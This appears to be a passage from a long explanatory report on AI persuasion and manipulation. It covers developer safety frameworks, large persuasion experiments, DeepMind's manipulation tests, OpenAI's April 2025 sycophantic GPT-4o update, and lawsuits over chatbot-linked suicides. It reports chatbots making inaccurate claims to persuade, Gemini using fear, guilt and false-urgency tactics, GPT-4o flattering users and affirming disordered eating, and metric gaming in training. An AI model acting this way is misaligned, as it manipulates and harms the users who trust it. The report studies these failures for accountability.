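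Google calls this threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". Once a model reaches it, the company must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal body must approve the case before external release. Google has also created a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, which it applies to weapons and AI research but not to manipulation.

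Google and OpenAI reasoned similarly but reached different decisions. Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of a highly manipulative model, because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also thought that society would have to solve much of the problem, but only Google kept the obligation to test.

A clause in Google's framework weakens that obligation by saying that the company may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. A rival's decision to stop tracking persuasion could therefore lead Google to accept more risk from persuasion too.

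Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for manipulation. Anthropic had published a study of its models' persuasiveness in April 2024, but it had not committed to act if they reached a given level of persuasiveness.

Google also classes harmful manipulation as misuse by outsiders, a heading that sycophancy fits poorly.

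### How researchers measure a change of mind

In most persuasion experiments, a participant rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her either to a chatbot instructed to persuade her or to a control group, and afterwards she rates the statement again. If the chatbot group then averages 61 and the control group 52, the effect is nine percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and the control group shows how much people's answers would have changed without the persuasion.

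An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in ten shifted ninety points and the rest did not shift.

The measured effect of a chatbot also depends on the control group. Some researchers have the control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Google DeepMind instead gave its control group cards with one-sided arguments. Because the cards also persuade people, the difference between the groups is smaller. A small effect in one experiment can therefore reflect as much persuasion as a large effect in another.

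### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted participants' views by 11.8 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

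Bigger models and messages tailored to the individual, which many people had feared, made little difference. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4.

Post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a finished model behaves, mattered more than model size. The GPT-4o of March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than that of August 2024, although both were about the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was also about 13 percentage points lower. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework 19 days after the date of the newer version. OpenAI could have found these differences with an experiment like this one, though nobody could have worked them out by reasoning about the model.

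The researchers also gave the models different instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was just told to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than facts. In general, the more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it was.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

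When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself did not seem to help. Presumably a model that has to produce twenty claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. The result suggests that developers could make a model more accurate without making it less useful to, say, a charity with a good case. One training method in the study raised accuracy by about five points without changing persuasiveness.

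The result for small models was less encouraging. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist who can do this doesn't need a model from OpenAI or Google, so those companies' frameworks will not stop him.

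### Chatbots against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

Human performance gives a baseline for judging whether nine or twelve points is a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

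| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only drew with the coached debaters.

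Participants could barely tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. A chatbot that supplies 37 claims appears to be giving reasons, but a reader who cannot check them is not really weighing them. A developer could reduce this risk by capping the length of replies on political topics, though users who want a thorough answer would get a less complete one.

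Political advertisements are a more realistic comparison for chatbots than world champions are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported a policy at all, so their percentage points are not comparable with Hackenburg's. In the first of their two experiments, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20 points, and a video of under a minute raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison favors the chatbots somewhat, since a seven-turn conversation takes much longer than a video.

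Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The instruction to use information made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive, although it had made models much more persuasive in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A developer therefore cannot assume that a finding about another developer's model applies to its own.

In that first experiment, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. GPT-4.1 argued against a higher minimum wage without objecting. This matters for OpenAI's plan to address persuasion by restricting political campaigning, because arguing one side of a policy question is a legitimate request, and a campaign's request would look much like a student's. The restriction can only work if OpenAI notices who is asking and how often.

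Studies disagree about whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Newer models probably explain some of the disagreement, and long conversations may explain more. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message.

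### DeepMind's tests for manipulation

All of these experiments measured persuasion without distinguishing fair methods from unfair ones. Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious investment funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictitious dietary supplements.

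The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the risky fund. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other they left the tactics to Gemini and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read the one-sided cards.

A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The second figure is more worrying for a developer, because a chatbot may manipulate customers even when a business with no ill intent has only told it to sell something.

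Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably change more people's beliefs. On public policy, Gemini was better than the cards at shifting beliefs and persuading people to agree to sign a petition, but it did about equally well with and without instructions to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, and disparaging an outside group with larger ones. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

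Gemini did best on finance, where it also got more people to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. It did worst on health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it duller to talk to. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other consumers. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so a company that tests only on Americans will learn little about its Indian users.

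These results make it harder to use a threshold like Google's. A developer can count manipulative tactics before release without recruiting thousands of people, but the count doesn't predict the model's effect on them. The developer therefore needs to measure the effect too, and to run both tests for each subject and country in which people might rely on the model. It could still object to the tactics on principle. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person by undermining her ability to reason, even if she ends up making the same choice.

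### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Propagandists and fraudsters mostly want people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

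Across the experimental conditions, the correlation between changes in people's opinions and increases in signing was close to zero. Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions most and increased signing least, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21 points. This may be because the chatbots changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed but had not yet acted.

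A developer that measures only opinions could therefore miss the models that are best at getting people to act. However, the actions in these studies, such as signing a petition, took little effort, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to change their vote as easily.

Persuading people to give away money is a slightly harder test. In the study with the canvassers, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised average donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence. The canvassers were probably more used to talking than typing. When participants got another chance to give about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

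The effects on opinions also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had disappeared.

### From the laboratory to elections

OpenAI's worries of 2019 have partly come true. In May 2024 it reported that it had caught five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, using its models to produce content such as comments and articles. It saw no sign that using the models had increased their audiences. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. OpenAI's reports cover only what it noticed on its own service, so we can't learn from them how many propagandists run free models on their own machines.

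The experiments measure what happens once someone is talking to a chatbot, but most of a campaign's work is getting people to start a conversation. The participants were paid, and the median conversation with the debaters, canvassers and chatbots lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1% of them are willing to chat for that long. If the AI moves those 10,000 people by 13 points, the average shift among everyone who got the text is 0.13 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the follow-up, less than 0.02 points will remain by the following year. But a sensible campaign would send its texts in the last week before the election, and 0.13 points can decide a very close race.

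Opponents also respond in real campaigns. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages portraying ChatGPT as biased towards the other party made it noticeably less persuasive, but did not eliminate its effect. Simply labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes DeepMind's toolkit as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but also notes that behaviour in the studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second is safer to rely on.

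Unlike the campaign, developers already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they come back without being paid. If a developer's training gave its chatbot a political slant, or an intruder tampered with it, even a small effect per conversation could add up. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A framework that treats manipulation as something outsiders do with the model is poorly suited to this case.

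The experiments are also a poor guide to manipulation within a relationship, such as that between a chatbot and a teenager who has confided in it every night for months. The persuaders and participants were strangers who discussed policy, money or supplements for a few minutes. Akbulut and colleagues did not study vulnerable people, and they name mental health, companionship and romance as subjects they did not test.

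## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that the chatbot was lavishing praise on them. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In the laboratory studies of persuasion, researchers had told the models to change people's minds, but GPT-4o flattered users without being told to, because OpenAI had accidentally trained it to do so.

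Some of the flattery was dangerous. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged people to act on impulse.

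### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. This is quick but changes a model's behaviour less than retraining does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the restored version first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

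Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI withdrew the version it called HH and went back only to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The company could replace its model within a day, but it had no version free of this problem that it was willing to restore.

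### How thumbs-up ratings taught the model to flatter

After training a model on examples of good answers, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

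The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer about the cereal café scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. It still wins when ratings count for 30%, by 7.1 to 6.2, and for 40%, by 6.8 to 6.6. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, so the model learns to flatter.

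An engineer who tested any one of these ten-point changes alone, starting from the original 80%, would have seen an honest model. OpenAI similarly tested many small changes separately and then combined them. Unlike the example, the real update also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published the weights.

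### What each check could detect

Offline evaluations score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. They can show that a model has become worse at coding, or in any other way the questions test. OpenAI's offline tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and bad answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Praise for a poor business plan falls into neither category. OpenAI also tests whether its most capable new models would help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, but a model that flatters its users can still pass those tests.

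In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version, HH, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. Such a test is good at detecting a change that annoys people immediately, but flattery can raise all three measures. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had also used ratings of this kind to train the model, so the A/B test had the same flaw as the training and could not reveal it.

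The remaining safeguard was the expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They could notice a problem that nobody had yet measured, and some of them did.

### The decision to launch

Some testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite what it called "subjective flags", a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account of the same name, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

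The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But an employee on the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it pushed too much to keep conversations going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps nobody copied that discussion into the formal test results. If the newspaper's account is right, though, OpenAI had a specific warning before launch.

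Testers can be wrong too, since there are few of them, they use chatbots differently from most people, and they may prefer the old tone. A company that let any tester veto any update would rarely release one. But the metrics were poor evidence of whether OpenAI's model had become more helpful or more flattering, because either change would have raised its thumbs-up ratings.

Before deciding whether to launch the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations bothered them, written a hundred similar prompts, and compared how the old and new versions answered them. This might have delayed a routine update by a few days.

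### A known harm that OpenAI did not measure

Sycophancy was a known risk, unlike the air pollution from early cars. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. But OpenAI did not know how sycophantic this particular version was, because it had not measured it.

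OpenAI could argue that it foresaw the flattery but not how much was at stake. It wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The argument is partly convincing, because flattery about a café matters less than flattery about stopping medication.

Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020 they examined Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology and that some users relied on to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

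In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may talk to it more. The finding was still a good reason to be suspicious of an update whose main attraction was that people came back more often.

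### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is and its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or were considering. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

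The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had caused a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as commercial systems and the other to disapprove.

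After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other participants rated themselves. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice.

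People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Some called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". A company that ran an A/B test on these two chatbots would therefore pick the one that gave worse advice, which is roughly what OpenAI did with HH.

A warm, human tone and a neutral, machine-like one had much the same effect on people's judgement, and telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not protect them. The testers who disliked HH's tone had thus noticed a symptom of the problem. If OpenAI had only cut the gushing adjectives and left the model agreeing with everyone, the model would have been less embarrassing but probably no safer.

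The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault. All the participants were in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do after one conversation, so we don't know how many later apologised.

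### Which promises OpenAI kept

Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm". OpenAI answered for the April update mainly to its users and the press, and judged itself against its own Model Spec. Lawsuits citing GPT-4o's design came later. Outsiders could therefore hold OpenAI mainly to the promises it made in April and May 2025.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, and at first it published the results. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5, its successor, a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The results from real users are more convincing, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn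 to score well without improving much elsewhere.

OpenAI then stopped publishing the scores for its default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports none. Neither the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor the August card for its successors, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but outsiders cannot check.

Instead, these cards report how models handle mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. These tests improve on those of April 2025 and followed work with more than 170 mental health experts, which OpenAI described in October 2025. But a chatbot can do well on a test of emotional reliance, for example by encouraging a user to see his friends, and still flatter him by praising a bad business plan.

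OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Whether it has kept this commitment is doubtful. In August 2026, the version of GPT-5.6 for paying users broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9% of its messages in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI launched it anyway, because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It had made a similar decision about GPT-5.3 Instant in March, after a smaller decline in performance.

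These online tests checked directly for bad responses, while the April 2025 A/B test measured what users liked. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, so the rate of nearly 10% does not apply to ordinary use. But a trial with a small share of users can easily miss a rare and serious failure, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The company has since been stricter about a different danger. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's hacking ability led OpenAI to require that Astra pass alignment tests before the company's own staff could use it widely.

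Some other promises are easier to assess. OpenAI did not properly announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It now names its incremental updates, and the August card compares the May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant separately. Users can also choose among several personalities, as OpenAI said they would. OpenAI promised an extra testing phase with volunteers only "in some cases", which is too vague to check.

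The incentive to please users remains. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and Surge AI describes a swift backlash from people who found the new model stiff and robotic. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a paper on the origins of sycophancy, cites a TechCrunch article reporting that OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o caused another backlash in 2026.

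### Testing on the public

OpenAI's main defence is that it cannot predict every issue, and that real use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss. This defence has some merit. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and no group of testers resembles all of them. Experts also make wrong predictions, as when the researchers in the study with MIT expected ChatGPT's humanlike voice to affect people's wellbeing and found that it made no difference.

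Learning this way puts users at risk, though they had not agreed to be in an experiment and mostly didn't know that the model had changed. Retraining the model does not undo the advice it has already given. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days when HH was in use, and they do not show how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

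OpenAI could have learned before release some of what it later learned from real use. For GPT-5, it built its sycophancy test from conversations that resembled real ones. For GPT-5.5, it estimated before release how often the model would produce forbidden content, based on user traffic with identifying details removed. It could have run old requests for advice through HH in the same way, without sending HH's answers to users.

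A company also learns from real use only what it looks for or what users complain about. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The users who complained about HH, the April update, had seen through the flattery. In March, by contrast, people had written to Altman and other executives that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

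## Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths: Character.AI and OpenAI

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025 because users complained, without any court involvement. But families of people who died after long conversations with a chatbot have sued the developers, mostly in California and Florida. They rely largely on rules that judges developed in cases about cars, power lines and psychiatric patients.

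### What a family has to prove

In a negligence case, the family must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that the breach caused the death. Foreseeability matters at every step, but how specific the risk must be varies. A duty often exists if the company's activity created a general risk of hurting people. For a breach, the risk must be specific enough that a careful company would have acted on it. For causation, the family must show that the death would probably not have happened without the breach, and that the death was the sort of harm the breach made more likely.

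Suicide makes causation harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the death and anyone else's negligence. The usual exceptions are hospitals and prisons, because they have custody of the person and can watch over them.

Under strict product liability, the family must instead prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product can be defective because of its design or because the maker left out a necessary warning. If a companion app has no age check, the jury in a negligence case considers whether a careful company would have added one. Under strict liability, the jury considers whether the app was unreasonably dangerous without one, and the company's good intentions do not matter.

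Foreseeability still matters in strict liability. A manufacturer must allow for predictable misuse of its product, and a claim about a missing warning usually depends on what the manufacturer knew or could have found out.

### How much care is reasonable?

The best-known test for when a precaution is due comes from the American judge Learned Hand. He set it out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L) (B < P × L).

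In an example with invented numbers, a companion app could add a system that detects suicidal talk and interrupts the role-play, at a cost of $2 million a year. The system would cut the yearly chance that the app contributes to a death from 30% to 5%. If we value the loss at $10 million, the system prevents an expected loss of 25% × $10 million, or $2.5 million a year. This is more than the system costs, so the company is negligent if it leaves it out. But if the risk without the system is really 20%, the system prevents only $1.5 million in expected losses a year, and the company may reasonably leave it out.

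Courts rarely do this calculation because nobody knows the probabilities well enough, and in the example a modest error reverses the answer. Jurors also dislike putting a price on a child's life, so judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Hand wrote two years later that the cost of care was the only one of the three quantities anyone could ever estimate, and that often they could not estimate even that.

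Still, the formula is a good guide to what the parties will argue. Developers will point out that the burden includes more than the cost of the software, since a system that interrupts suicidal users will also interrupt teenagers writing sad stories. Families will point out that if a service handles a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will happen about 100 times a day.

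### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters, some of them created by users. Megan Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In an order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the case go ahead. The defendants had asked her to dismiss it, and at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The account that follows is therefore Garcia's version, which no jury has tested.

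The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people are used to words coming from a person. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google supplied the company with specialised computing from 2023. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the technology and rehired both founders.

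Until that month the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Its characters stammered, appeared to be typing, and often insisted they were real people. Sewell began using it in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In his last messages, Sewell promised a character he would come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to do so as soon as possible.

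A filter that searches for words about suicide would find nothing in that last exchange. But in an earlier conversation, he had called himself meaningless and the world cruel, and had promised the character that he would keep living. Software that checked his whole chat history with the character would have had a much better chance of detecting the danger.

Google's employees had foreseen that people would read too much into a chatbot's words, and researchers had published the same warning in 2021. That warning is more general than a prediction that a lonely boy would fall in love with a character, but it is specific enough to suggest a test, such as having adults play unhappy teenagers for a few weeks and reading the characters' replies.

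The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over a chatbot like a hospital's custody of a patient. But she found a duty on another basis, because Florida law imposes one whenever an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers and released the app anyway, which was enough at that stage.

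Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally refuse to apply product liability to ideas and words, so if a game's story inspires a killing, the victim's family cannot sue the publisher for making a defective product. But a Florida court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product in a case where a pedestrian blamed its design for distracting a driver. Conway likewise allowed Garcia to sue over design choices, such as the missing age check, the humanlike mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. The EU defines software as a product by statute.

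The line is hard to maintain in practice. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that one cannot discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it tells people. This is a good objection to the complaint about mannerisms, since a character's stammer is part of how it is written. It is weaker against the complaint about the missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations.

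Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so. Goldman considers this plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech is, and the only question is who the speaker is. He seems right, but calling the output speech would not end such a case, because American law makes people liable for some speech, including fraud and defamation.

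Google had to stay in the case too. Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app, which could make it liable as a component maker, and had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. Conway thought Google's internal research made it plausible that the company actually knew the product was defective. Goldman replied that the problems may have been fixed after 2021, which the judge could not consider before seeing evidence.

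She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for this claim, and the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or happen in the plaintiff's presence. The company's alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. The settlement came before a judge had decided, on the evidence, whether the chatbot's output was speech, or a jury had decided whether the app caused Sewell's death.

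Character.AI then announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company announced in early December that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data.

Liability can deter a company only if it expects to be around to pay. Character Technologies went bankrupt later in the year it settled, and its founders had already returned to Google in 2024. Garcia had alleged that the Google deal left behind "a shell of a company". The risk that a developer won't be able to pay is a practical reason to let families sue a large supplier as well. Goldman worries that if anyone who supplies a model can be liable for whatever others build with it, suppliers may stop letting outsiders build on their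 models, and the biggest companies will become even more dominant.

### Raine and the terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

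OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had not caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken the terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT just the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

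The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they also mean that ChatGPT gave a response meant for people in danger more than 100 times and then continued the conversation. According to the parents, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. It is hard for a company to argue that it could not foresee a use it had built software to detect. A jury would also need to know what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, because a helpline number does little good if the next reply undermines it.

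### When a forbidden use is still the developer's concern

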